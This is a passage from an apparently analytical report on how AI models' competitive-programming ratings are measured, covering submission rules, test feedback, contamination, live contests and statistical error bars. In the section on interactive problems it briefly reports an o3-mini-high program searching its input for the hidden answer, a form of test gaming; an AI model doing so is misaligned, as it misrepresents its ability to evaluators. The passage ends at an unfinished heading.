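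*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) describes the same pattern for medals. Its leading models reached medal thresholds in past IOI and ICPC World Finals contests even though their single-attempt success rates were fairly low. Evaluations still differ in how many submissions they allow. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses up to eight per problem and deducts for the expected number of failures, while the headline ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* allow one. This difference alone can separate two models' ratings by several hundred points, and the assumed order of failed and accepted submissions also affects the ratings.

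### Tools, tests and feedback

Letting a model run code doesn't give it an unfair advantage, because human contestants also compile their programs and try the examples. Stronger contestants check a fast solution by comparing its outputs with those of a slow but reliable one, and o3 did the same when it could run code. A model without these tools therefore gets a lower rating than it would under human conditions. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, which had no tools, with 125 by people of similar rating, and found that 45 more of o3-mini's failed on the printed examples.

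o3 had an advantage over people in a live round, who see only pretest results until it is too late to resubmit. OpenAI ran every o3 submission on the full tests and let o3 try again after a failure. OpenAI argued that the advantage was small because pretests in Division 1 are usually strong and o3 rarely needed a second submission.

The published results support this. o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems on the first submission, so better feedback could have helped on only the other eleven. If o3 had lost all eleven, its problem-based rating would have dropped by about 300 points, to 2530. That would require a failed program to have passed the pretests on all eleven problems, which is very unlikely if the pretests are as strong as OpenAI says. A simulated entry also can't earn points by hacking other people's programs, which has a small effect in the other direction.

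Some developers don't have the official tests. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) built substitute tests for their study of Codeforces ratings, *When Elo Lies*. They asked a language model to write difficult inputs and took the correct outputs from the official solutions, which gave them 13,691 tests for 260 problems, or about 53 per problem. Testers on Codeforces put a lot of effort into finding inputs that break plausible but wrong programs. If the substitute tests miss such an input, a wrong program counts as correct and the rating goes up.

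Problems with more than one valid answer are harder still, because they also need programs to check the answers. Zheng, Dong and colleagues had another model write these checkers, and dropped 111 problems that they could not verify this way. Dropping them may also raise ratings, because many such problems are constructive (they ask for any object that meets certain conditions). In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, most models were rated below 1500 on constructive problems.

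OpenAI left out much less, omitting one contest because its interactive problem was inconvenient to grade. In an interactive problem, the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's program and works out its answer from the replies. Models were weak at these in 2025. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high was rated 2116 overall but only about 1500 on interactive problems. One program by o3-mini-high looked for the hidden answer in its input, where it appears only in the format that people use for hacking.

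If o3 had performed 600 points below its average across the entire missing contest, including that contest would have lowered its 13-contest average by about 46 points. Only one of the contest's problems was interactive, so the real effect was probably smaller. The effect could be larger in an evaluation that leaves out every interactive problem.

### Seeing the problems in advance

A person in a live round sees new problems. After the round, the problems, the official explanations and thousands of accepted programs are on the internet, where developers collect training data. A model trained on them may reproduce a solution it has already seen instead of working one out. This can only raise the rating, by an amount that depends on how much the model retained.

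MikeMirzayanov's original rules let contestants use any information on the internet, as long as they didn't copy code. That does little harm during a live round, when nobody has published a solution yet. In a simulated entry, the same rule would give the model access to published solutions.

Contestants raised the concern that models may have trained on the test problems as soon as OpenAI announced the o1 models in September 2024. In a discussion started by sberens, one commenter joked that "training on test is all you need". Another gave o1-mini, reportedly rated 1650, five problems rated 1600. It solved three on the first try, and its rating predicts 2.9. But five problems are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and the commenter couldn't tell whether the model had seen the official explanations.

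OpenAI tested o3 only on contests held after the model's training data ended. It also searched that data for text similar in meaning to the test problems, and found that o3 had not seen the problems. During training, it monitored progress mainly on Division 2 problems and built the Division 1 test set later, so it wasn't adjusting the model to the test contests. These are good precautions, but outsiders can't repeat the search because they don't have the training data.

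*LiveCodeBench Pro* collects problems while the contests are still running, before any solutions appear. A model whose training has already ended can't have seen those solutions, but a later model could have trained on them. The ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* fell sharply on the most recent contests. o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell nearly 600 points to around 1400.

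Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to choose tasks that AI systems fail, to limit cheating, or that contest styles had gradually changed. Memorization of the older contests would produce the same decline. Chance may also contribute, since a model's rating from a single contest typically varies by 300 to 500 points. The decline shows why the date of a test contest matters, but it has several possible causes, so it is not an estimate of the effect of contamination.

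Using less familiar contests also reduces the risk. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) draws 83 problems from seven contests that the major platforms don't host, and judges the answers on the complete official tests. It ranks each model on the scoreboard by the number of problems solved and ignores time penalties, which removes the advantage of instant answers. The result is a percentile among human teams, not a rating, so it doesn't offer the comparison with individuals that makes a Codeforces rating attractive.

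### What a human control would show

Having people take the same kind of test would show how much the use of past contests changes results by itself. Codeforces already offers this through virtual participation, which it describes as "as close as possible to participation on time". It tells people not to use it if they have seen the problems.

Researchers could recruit people with well-established live ratings and have them enter past rounds virtually. They would convert these people's places into performance ratings with the procedure that developers use for AI systems, then compare the results with the same people's performance ratings in live rounds. The comparison would also include the effect of better feedback, because according to djm03178, virtual entrants get their verdicts from all the tests and can resubmit after a failure, as o3 could. The researchers would have to recalculate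 some scores, because Codeforces uses only ICPC-style scoring for virtual contests.

No published data set appears to compare the same people's virtual and live results. The available evidence is anecdotal. Saksham_Sahgal (2022), in *why I perform well in virtual contest but fail to perform well*, blamed worse live results on pressure and fear of losing rating points. __fn__ reported the same pattern after months of regular virtual contests, and described failing to solve a problem during a live round, then solving it within ten minutes after it ended. These accounts can't show how common or how large the difference is. Someone whose live results are better has no reason to ask for advice, and people may forget the virtual contests they abandoned.

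It wouldn't be difficult to calculate the rating change that a virtual result would have brought. When Radin_Zahedi asked how to evaluate one, another user linked to a tool that does this, with a warning that it might not handle the newer rules for new accounts correctly. A researcher would still need to remove fake entries, in which someone submits every solution within a few minutes.

Research on related questions suggests that contest conditions affect performance. *The Effect of Peer Pressure on Performance in Crowdsourcing Contests* compared coders of equal ability who had competed in different groups. Those near the bottom of a strong group performed 17% worse than those near the top of a weak one. The study attributes the gap to choking under pressure and deliberate risk-taking rather than reduced effort. But this gap has no direct equivalent in rating points, and both groups were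 competing live. *Evaluating Performance Consistency in Competitive Programming* (2025) examines how well university teams' Codeforces ratings match their results at on-site ICPC contests, but both kinds of contest are live.

Even if people performed 100 points better in virtual contests, o3's rating wouldn't necessarily be 100 points too high. Part of the difference would come from nerves, which affect people in live rounds but presumably don't affect o3 in either setting. The finding would more directly show that people's live ratings understate what they can do in the calmer conditions of a simulated entry. It also wouldn't measure the effects of parallel work, mass sampling or contamination, since none of these would affect people's results in a virtual contest.

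A simpler control needs no new contests. Researchers could take the live results of people rated around 2700, replace their real times with the median scores that OpenAI used for o3, and recalculate their ratings. This would show how far the rule moves a known rating, though not how fast o3 is. They could do the same with the first-minute assumption from *CodeElo* to check the estimate of 200 to 300 points. The most direct test of the AI system itself is to enter it in a live contest, as OpenAI did with o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI.

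## What happened when AI systems entered contests live?

A live entry removes most of the differences in timing, judging and prior exposure that complicate a simulated one, leaving computing power as the main difference. OpenAI's o1-ioi finished only in the 49th percentile in a live contest in 2024, but AI systems have since won live contests against some of the world's best programmers. None of those wins came on Codeforces, so they are only indirect evidence about the simulated Codeforces ratings. Most came on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that has let a few AI developers take part.

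### ALE-Agent's live record

AtCoder's algorithm contests resemble Codeforces rounds. Each AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) instead sets one optimisation problem whose best possible answer can't be found in practice, such as choosing 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and planning the shortest route that serves them. The judge runs each program on many inputs and usually adds up the scores. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two, and around 1,000 people enter each contest.

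The Japanese company Sakana AI built ALE-Agent for these contests. The agent uses language models to write many programs in parallel, tests them, and develops the most promising ones. AtCoder let it compete in real time under the account name fishylene. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives the agent's first two results, and a later company post reports its first win.

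| Contest | ALE-Agent's place | Field |
|---|---|---|
| AHC046, early 2025 | 154th | Top 16% |
| AHC047, May 2025 | 21st | More than 1,000 people |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 1st | 804 people |

In AHC058, contestants had to plan production using machines that make apples and machines that build those machines. ALE-Agent submitted nothing for two hours, then moved into first place with its first submission. It briefly traded the lead with yosupo, who finished second, and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours into the contest.

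Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, Nochide thought people were still better at gaining such insight and that the agent's advantage had come from the amount of trial and error it did. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, was more impressed by the method. The agent's program could rebuild large parts of its plan at once, which let it escape from mediocre plans, and the problem setters had not anticipated this approach.

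ALE-Agent competed under the same rules as everyone else but with different resources. It called its language models 4,773 times in four hours, or about once every three seconds, and the whole run cost about $1,300. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program a dozen times at most in a contest of that length.

After the win, Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2592 for the agent, which would place it 66th among active users. For comparison, AtCoder lists Shun_PI, a finalist in its 2026 heuristic championship, at 3113. The agent could win a contest with 804 people and still rank 66th because the rating covers all of its contests, which AtCoder combines in an unusual way.

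### AtCoder's heuristic rating

AtCoder gives each entrant a performance rating for every contest, which it calls simply a "performance". As atcoder_official explained when announcing a 2023 contest, the heuristic rating could never fall, because it valued people's best performances over their average. siman-man (2023), in *AHC rating calculation*, wrote the rule out as a short program. It has three steps:

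1. For each contest with performance p, compute the 100 values p − 724.5 ln(j), for j from 1 to 100. The first is p itself, the second is p − 502 and the third is p − 796.
2. Put the values from all contests into one list, highest first, and call them Q_1, Q_2 and so on.
3. Take a weighted average of the top 100, in which each value counts about 0.827 times as much as the one above it.

rating = Σ Q_i R^i / Σ R^i, with i from 1 to 100 and R = 0.8272

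The top value has 17% of the weight and the top ten together have 85%, so a bad result falls too far down the list to matter. The formula also keeps newcomers' ratings low. One performance of 2000 gives a rating of only 1000, five give 1744, ten give 1917, and forty give 2000.

With many contests, an uneven record can earn a much higher rating than a steady one:

| Record over 40 contests | Average performance | Rating |
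|---|---|---|
| 1200 every time | 1200 | 1200 |
| 1800 in ten contests, 800 in thirty | 1050 | 1717 |

AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* announced two changes for 2025. Performances now lose value as they age, so ratings can fall, and short contests count half as much as long ones. If the other constants stayed the same, the top value from a short contest has about 9% of the weight, so winning AHC058 alone could not have lifted ALE-Agent to the top of the list.

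The rest of the 2592 rating comes from at most twelve earlier contests, AHC046 to AHC057, and Sakana AI changed the agent between contests. The version from May 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the December version used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The rating therefore summarizes Sakana AI's 2025 entries better than it summarizes the system that won.

### Average performance or rating?

Sakana AI and AtCoder also built a simulated version of these contests. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 40 past heuristic contests, with a smaller set of ten for cheaper tests. The benchmark computes both an AtCoder-style rating and an average performance, which is the mean of the performances across contests. Quan and colleagues use the same kind of average for Codeforces.

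Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend judging AI systems by their average performance. They explain that AtCoder designed its rating to influence how people behave. A bad result does no harm, so people have no reason to submit only when they expect a high place, and they can try risky strategies. An AI system in a benchmark attempts every problem anyway, and one exceptional result can inflate its rating. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page also shows average performance by default.

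The results for o3-high, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting, illustrate the problem. Its average performance was 1044, well below the human mean of 1260, but its rating was 1456, slightly above the human mean of 1414. It reached a performance of 1600 in only two of the 40 contests, while people on average reach that level in nearly a quarter of theirs.

Unevenness is probably only part of the explanation. The benchmark counts o3-high as having entered 40 contests, while the human rating distribution that Imajuku and colleagues plot includes anyone who has entered at least five. Under the older formula, someone who performs at the same level in five contests is rated 256 points below that level, but the gap is gone after 40.

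The benchmark's results for o4-mini-high show how much the set of contests matters. That model spent up to four hours improving its program for each problem. Imajuku and colleagues then scored the same programs on both the full benchmark and the set of ten:

| o4-mini-high | All 40 contests | Set of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 1520 (top 22.3% of people) | 1411 (top 31.2%) |
| Rating | 2104 (top 11.8%) | 1386 (top 48.2%) |

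The average performance falls by 109 points and the rating by 718. The average is lower because the ten contests are harder than the rest. They also include none of the six contests in which the model performed above 2000. Under the older formula, forty performances of 1520 each would give a rating of 1520, and ten of 1411 each would give 1328, a difference of only 192 points. Most of the 718-point fall therefore comes from losing those six results.

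A rating of 2104 also makes the model look more consistent than it was. It performed at 1600 or better in 32.5% of contests, while people rated 2050 to 2150 did so in 56.2% and people rated 1600 to 1700 did so in 33.9%. But the model reached 2400 slightly more often than people with similar ratings (5.0% of contests against 4.0%).

### Did the simulated score predict the live results?

ALE-Agent has both live and simulated results, but they come from different versions of the agent. On the set of ten contests, the full agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average performance of 1879 and a rating of 2222. It averaged 2285 in short contests and 1474 in long ones.

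In its first live contest, the short AHC046, the agent performed at 1915, 370 points below its simulated average for that format. But the version that competed was still in development and lacked the expert advice on optimisation techniques that Sakana AI wrote into the full agent's prompts. In December the agent's live rating was 370 points above its simulated one, though by then it had newer language models. The live and simulated agents differed in both cases, so neither gap is much evidence of how a simulated entry differs from a live one.

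Imajuku and colleagues checked the benchmark's scoring by submitting ALE-Agent's program for AHC039 to AtCoder. In the simulated contest, the program had a performance of 2880, which corresponded to 5th place, and its official score also matched 5th place. This confirms that the benchmark scored that program correctly, but not whether the agent would have found the program during the live contest.

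The remaining differences favour AI systems in some ways and people in others. An AI system in the benchmark can use techniques that people didn't have when the older contests took place, but it can't see the live leaderboard, which human entrants sometimes use to guess how their rivals are approaching the problem. Imajuku and colleagues found no notable change in the models' performance around their training cutoff dates, which suggests that memorised solutions played little part.

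The simulated results did correctly show where the agent was weak. Sakana AI reports that the agent struggled in two-week contests and with problems that don't suit simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution and occasionally accepts a worse one. All three live results in the table above come from four-hour contests, so they mostly show how the agent performs in its better format.

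### The World Tour Finals

Each year AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best contestants in each category to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 event and entered a model in the heuristic final. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model ran for ten hours without help, under the same rules as the finalists, and came second.

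The winner was the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho and used to work at OpenAI. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion and 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The margin can't be converted into rating points because the scoring formula is specific to the problem. The model's second place is also specific to that system, which heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* describes as specially adapted.

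In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

The contest ran over two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* required at least five minutes between submissions and allowed none between 22:00 and 08:00. The overnight rule restricts only submissions, so it doesn't necessarily stop a program from searching while the finalists sleep.

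The algorithm final took place the next day and lasted seven hours. Its five problems had definite right answers, which makes it closer to a Codeforces round. The human field was about as strong as possible, with tourist, rated 3797, first on AtCoder's list of finalists, *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English*. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up.

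One win against 12 people is weak evidence by itself, because a system no better than the average finalist would win a given division about once in 13 attempts. It would win both about once in 169, assuming the two results are independent. The margins make luck an even less likely explanation.

The algorithm final also allows a rough comparison between practice on old contests and a live entry. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the event that the system had typically solved every problem in earlier contests in under an hour. In the live final it did about as well on problems A, B and C, but D took about three hours and several failed attempts, and E took even longer.

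Minaiev's explanation was that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before. If so, the old contests were too easy to show where the system would slow down. The models may also have seen material about the old problems in training. One final isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but either way the practice results made the system look faster than it turned out to be.

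The order of difficulty was different for people. None of the 12 finalists solved C, which the system solved quickly. At least one finalist must have solved D, since C and E were the only problems no finalist solved.

The system had no internet access. OpenAI gave it a small amount of supporting software that let it use more computing power during the contest, an option the finalists didn't have. Minaiev described the underlying model as comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and said the team couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

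### Nvidia's run at the 2026 olympiad

At the IOI, AI systems went from average to first place in two years. A year after o1-ioi, an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports that an Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 in August 2026, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (Global Times, 2026) confirms that score and puts the field at nearly 400 people.

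Nvidia's system worked under many of the same conditions as the contestants. It attempted the problems during the official competition, before their public release. Both had two five-hour sessions with three problems each, no internet access, and at most 50 submissions per problem, no more than one a minute. Both could run code locally, and they used the same submission platform, so they got the same kind of feedback.

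The system had far more computing power than the human contestants, using up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. It worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it generated about 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it generated 1,000 programs and again submitted ten. That came to about 1,800 programs per problem and nearly 11,000 overall. Ficek and colleagues say their result does not compare people and AI with equal resources.

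The run was also unofficial. The olympiad did not supervise or rank it, so the evidence that Nvidia followed the rules is the company's own account. AtCoder, in contrast, made OpenAI's 2026 entries an official part of its finals.

Even with 760 processors, Nvidia had to run the model at reduced numerical precision because of the contest's time limit. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the previous year's problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. A developer who simulates an entry with assumed submission times doesn't have to give up accuracy for speed, so the resulting rating may come from a slower and stronger configuration than the developer could use in a real contest.

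Ficek and colleagues later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. It scored 521.72 on average, with a range of 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu. This range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 22 points, which makes the live margin of 37.1 points less than two standard deviations. The system would probably outscore Xu in most repeat runs, but not all.

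Xu's score is the highest of nearly 400, and the top score in a large field usually also owes something to luck. Beating it in a single run is therefore harder than matching the best contestant's average level. However, the olympiad doesn't rate competitors, so the result can't be compared directly with any of the Codeforces figures.

### Autumn 2026

Much of a live test is missing when people try new problems on AI systems shortly after a contest, as a Codeforces round in November shows. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易), describes giving three models a problem from that Division 1 round, held five days earlier. Only one of the 519 contestants, Kevin114514 (rated 3659), had solved it, at minute 109 of the two-hour round. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5.

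The problem was newer than the models' training data, and the models had no internet access. But they had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had to divide their time among seven. The testers also never submitted the models' programs to Codeforces. They checked the programs' answers on small cases against those of a slow but reliable program. On six larger cases, they could check only that the two models' answers agreed. A program that was too slow, or wrong on some large input, could have passed these checks.

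The third model, Claude Opus 5.5, returned no program. Its response ended with a command to test its conjecture by brute force, which it could not run because the testers had switched off its tools. A contestant could have run that test.

The clearest live result of the season came from ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run faster. The contest doesn't produce a skill rating. Writing for the problem setters in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026) explains that the organisers put no limits on the use of AI. An entrant named kawasy got the top score with a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code that ran for the full eight hours without intervention. In *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, laiso (2026) attributes the win largely to more than three months of preparation, including practice on past contests. Many other teams also used Claude Code or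 similar tools, so the standings don't show how the system would have placed against people working without AI.

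## How much does the rating change when the system does not?

Most of the live wins came from a single entry, which is weak evidence of how the same system would do next time. Simulated entries offer better evidence because they are easy to repeat. In simulations, an unchanged model's rating can move by hundreds of points because of the choice of contests, the order of its submissions, or luck.

*When Elo Lies*, a 2026 study by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, notes that the company DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and later reported 1530 for the same version.

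### The two ratings of DeepSeek-R1

The two ratings came from different tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases the 2029 on ten Division 2 contests. The 1530 comes from DeepSeek's model card for an updated version, R1-0528, which lists the original R1's rating in a row labelled "Codeforces-Div1". NVIDIA's copy of the card has the same label. For most other tests, the card repeats the original R1's scores exactly, including 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek had changed the programming test but not the model. Zheng, Dong and colleagues misleadingly call the 1530 a revision of the 2029.

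Comparing ratings across the two documents can reverse the order of two models. The updated R1-0528 is rated 1930 on the card, 99 points below the original R1's 2029 in the other document, but it scores 400 points higher than the original when both take the same Division 1 test.

The change of division may not explain the whole drop. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng and colleagues rated DeepSeek-R1 at 1191 on Division 2 contests and 1319 on Division 1 contests, so the rating was higher in the harder division. But their method doesn't use the standings, and DeepSeek's may. Leaked problems are another possible cause. Guo and colleagues don't give the dates of their ten contests, and acknowledge that their filter for leaked test material can't catch paraphrases.

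Like DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini has conflicting ratings. Guo and colleagues rated it 1820, while Quan and colleagues rated it 1578 in *CodeElo*, or 1541 on Division 2 contests alone. The figure in circulation when the model came out was 1650. The overall ratings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are much closer, at 717 from Guo and colleagues and 710 from *CodeElo*, although *CodeElo* rates it 616 on Division 2 alone.

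### Submission order, division and repeated runs

To measure such effects under controlled conditions, Zheng, Dong and colleagues collected 79 contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could build complete tests. They tested five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each comparison used only eight of the contests, two from each division. A language model wrote the test inputs.

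Zheng, Dong and colleagues first compared ratings under the best assumed order of submissions, with a correct program first, and the worst, with every failed program before a correct one. The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3-235B in Codeforces Round 1028 (Div. 2).

That was an extreme case. For DeepSeek V3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem, the smallest number, and rose to 70 with nine. Even the 17-point average came mostly from one contest. The differences across the eight contests had a standard deviation of 46 points, and none could be negative because the best order can never score below the worst. That combination is possible only if one contest accounts for about nine tenths of the total.

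Developers can also avoid the problem by averaging over random orders, as Wang and colleagues did for Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models. With three correct programs out of nine, the average is 1.5 failures before the first success, compared with none in the best order and six in the worst. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) averages the rating itself over random selections and orders of ten programs per problem. The best and worst orders are reasonable assumptions only if something other than chance sets the order, such as the ranking function that OpenAI used for o3.

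The choice of division had a larger effect. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. But each average covers only two contests (2242 and 1898 in Division 2).

MiniMax-M2's average rating of 2054 in Division 1 is even less informative. Zheng, Dong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1,352 for its two contests, so the two ratings were about 1098 and 3010, neither of them close to the average. DeepSeek V3.1 also got exactly 1098 in one of those contests, presumably because both models solved nothing and tied for last place.

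With so few contests, large gaps can appear by chance. If a model's rating typically varies by 400 points from one contest to another, the mean of two contests has a standard error of 283. With five models and four divisions, there are 30 gaps between a model's average in one division and its average in another. The largest would typically be around 800 to 900 points even if the division made no difference. The 1,122-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of division.

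The division does affect the rating, though, partly because the contestants in each division limit how high or low a rating can go. *CodeElo* has better evidence of this, with o1-mini rated 1906 over ten Division 3 contests and 1197 over eight combined rounds for Divisions 1 and 2. The gap of 709 points is between three and four times its standard error, assuming the same variation of 400 points per contest.

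For the third comparison, Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests. In each run, the model wrote three programs per problem, and the researchers assumed the worst submission order in their calculation.

| Model | Average ratings over eight contests | Range | Implied run-to-run standard deviation in one contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Between 1919 and 1948 | 29 | About 45 |
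| DeepSeek V3.1 | From 1365 to 1580 | 215 | 300 to 350 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 1832, 1503 and 1483 | 349 | About 550 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the run averages multiplied by √8, because averaging eight contests reduces the noise by that factor. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, but it differs greatly between models. Kimi K2 received nearly the same rating in every run, while MiniMax-M2 could have ranked above or below several other models depending on the run.

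A single problem can account for much of this. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its two ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points. That difference alone moves an eight-contest average by 168 points.

### From one contest to the next

When a model is run once on a set of past contests, its rating depends on both the luck of the run and the luck of which problems came up. In *CodeElo*, the combined standard deviation was 300 to 500 points for most models. Quan and colleagues attribute this to weak models solving so few problems that one more changes their rating greatly.

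Wang and colleagues published the rating for each of their 51 contests, so readers can see where the variation comes from. The ratings have a standard deviation of 387 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 355 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model got 2631 in Round 1015 and 2673 in Round 1028 (Div. 1), but only 938 in the Division 1 contest where it solved nothing.

Its ratings were far more variable in some divisions than in others:

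| Division | Contests | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 6 | 938 | 2673 | About 630 |
| Division 3 | 9 | 1699 | 1733 | About 10 |

The model's ratings varied less in Division 3 because it solved most of the problems there and usually reached the highest rating that the calculation allowed, not because it was 60 times steadier. The same limit applied in Round 1028 (Div. 2), where the larger model placed 5th and the smaller one 339th, yet both have a rating of 2018. A low standard deviation can therefore mean that the contests were too easy to measure the model's skill.

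Near the bottom of the standings, a small difference in placement can change the rating by hundreds of points. In Round 1021 (Div. 1), the larger model solved one problem and placed 625th of 651, for a rating of 1568. The smaller model solved none and came last, 26 places lower, for a rating of 982, a difference of 586 points.

The models' uneven abilities probably add to the variation. Wang and colleagues found that a model could solve a very difficult problem but get stuck on a relatively easy one in the same contest. It did well on problems that needed only a standard technique or a long but straightforward program, and often failed on those that required experimenting with small cases. Its rating in a given round therefore depends heavily on which kinds of problems the setters chose.

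A large field doesn't remove this noise. According to the Codeforces post *Analyzing rating formulas*, results from one contest against 600 people vary much more than results from 600 separate contests. For the separate contests, the Elo formula would imply a standard error of about 14 points at best.

### How averaging reduces the noise

Averaging a model's rating over more contests reduces this variation. If the rating from a single contest has variance σ² and the contests are independent, the average over k contests has variance σ²/k. Its standard error is σ/√k, so halving the standard error requires four times as many contests.

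Repeated runs help too, but only with part of the noise. Let σ_c² be the variance that comes from the problems and σ_r² the variance that comes from the run. With k contests and m runs on each, the variance of the average is

σ_c²/k + σ_r²/(km)

Suppose both standard deviations are 300 points. One run on 12 contests then has a standard error of 122. More runs on the same contests could not reduce it below 87, while one run on 54 contests reduces it to 58. *DeepSeek-V4* averages over random selections, which removes some of the chance variation between runs, but the rating still depends on which 14 Division 1 contests DeepSeek chose.

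A person's live rating is a moving average, and its variance follows from the update rule. If the newest contest has weight w and the performance rating in it is P, then

R_new = (1 − w) R_old + w P

Let V be the variance of the live rating. The old rating and the new performance are independent, so their variances add after multiplying by the squares of the weights. Once the rating has settled, V is the same before and after the update:

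V = (1 − w)² V + w² σ²

Solving for V gives

V = σ² w / (2 − w)

In an appendix to *CodeElo*, Quan and colleagues conclude instead that the live variance converges to σ², the full variance of one contest. That would be true only for w = 1, when each contest replaces the rating entirely. With their assumed w = 1/2, the results have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting from the latest. The squares of these weights add up to 1/3, so the live variance is a third of σ².

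rng_58 derived a weight of about 1/4 for Codeforces, which gives a live variance of about σ²/7. Entering more contests does not reduce this variance.

The noise reaches 94% of its final variance after five contests. An error in the starting rating takes longer to disappear. About 6% of it remains after ten contests, so someone who started 1,000 points too low would still be about 56 points too low.

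rng_58 proposed smaller updates for experienced competitors, which would lower w to about 1/10. The variance would then settle at σ²/19. The cost would be a rating that responds more slowly when somebody really improves.

### Error bars for published ratings

The table gives standard errors for the range of contest-to-contest variation that Quan and colleagues found:

| Rating based on | Standard deviation of 300 per contest | 400 | 500 |
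|---|---|---|---|
| One contest | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| A live rating with w = 1/4 | 113 | 151 | 189 |
| Average over 12 contests | 87 | 115 | 144 |
| Average over 54 contests | 41 | 54 | 68 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which is 170 to 280 points for 12 contests and 80 to 130 points for 54.

OpenAI's rating of 2724 for o3 in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* comes from 12 contests. A standard deviation of 400 would give an interval from about 2500 to 2950, which extends below the International Grandmaster threshold. But o3 solved most of the problems in its test contests, so it was much less exposed to the all-or-nothing results that make weaker models' ratings vary. The problem-based calculation for o3 gave a standard error of about 70, or 140 points either way. This is probably too narrow, because it assumes that success on one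 problem is unrelated to success on the others in the same contest. A reasonable error bar for 2724 is therefore between 140 and 230 points either way.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek-R1's drop from 2029 to 1530. The first figure comes from ten contests, so with a standard deviation of 400, its standard error is 126. If the second also came from ten contests, the difference would have a standard error of 179, and the 499-point drop would be 2.8 times that. The gap between 1541 and 1820 for o1-mini on Division 2 contests is less clear, at about 1.9 times its standard error, so the particular contests used might explain most of it.

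None of these error bars include systematic errors, such as those from an unrealistic assumption about submission times. If instant submission adds 200 to 300 points to a rating, it adds them in every contest, so averaging over 54 contests instead of 12 narrows the error bar but does not remove the extra points.

Two models can be compared more precisely than either can be rated if they enter the same contests. A hard round tends to lower both ratings, and subtracting one rating from the other removes this shared effect. In the Nemotron-Cascade results, for example, the larger model averaged 136 points more than the smaller one across the 50 contests with legible ratings for both.

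| How the 136-point difference is analysed | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As if the models had faced separate sets of contests | 74 | 1.8 |
| Contest by contest, on the same set | 43 | 3.2 |

The second analysis makes it fairly clear which model is better, while the first leaves real doubt. The true difference is probably larger than 136 points, since the two models had identical ratings in 26 of the 50 contests, often because both had reached the limit.

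A comparison between models from different developers rarely has this advantage. If each developer chooses its own 12 contests, the difference between the two models' ratings has a standard error of 163 points, assuming a standard deviation of 400. One model would then have to lead by about 320 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend fixing the contests and the submission order, and running every model several times. The paired results suggest that fixing the contests is especially valuable, because it removes noise that extra runs can't remove.

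### Are people any steadier?

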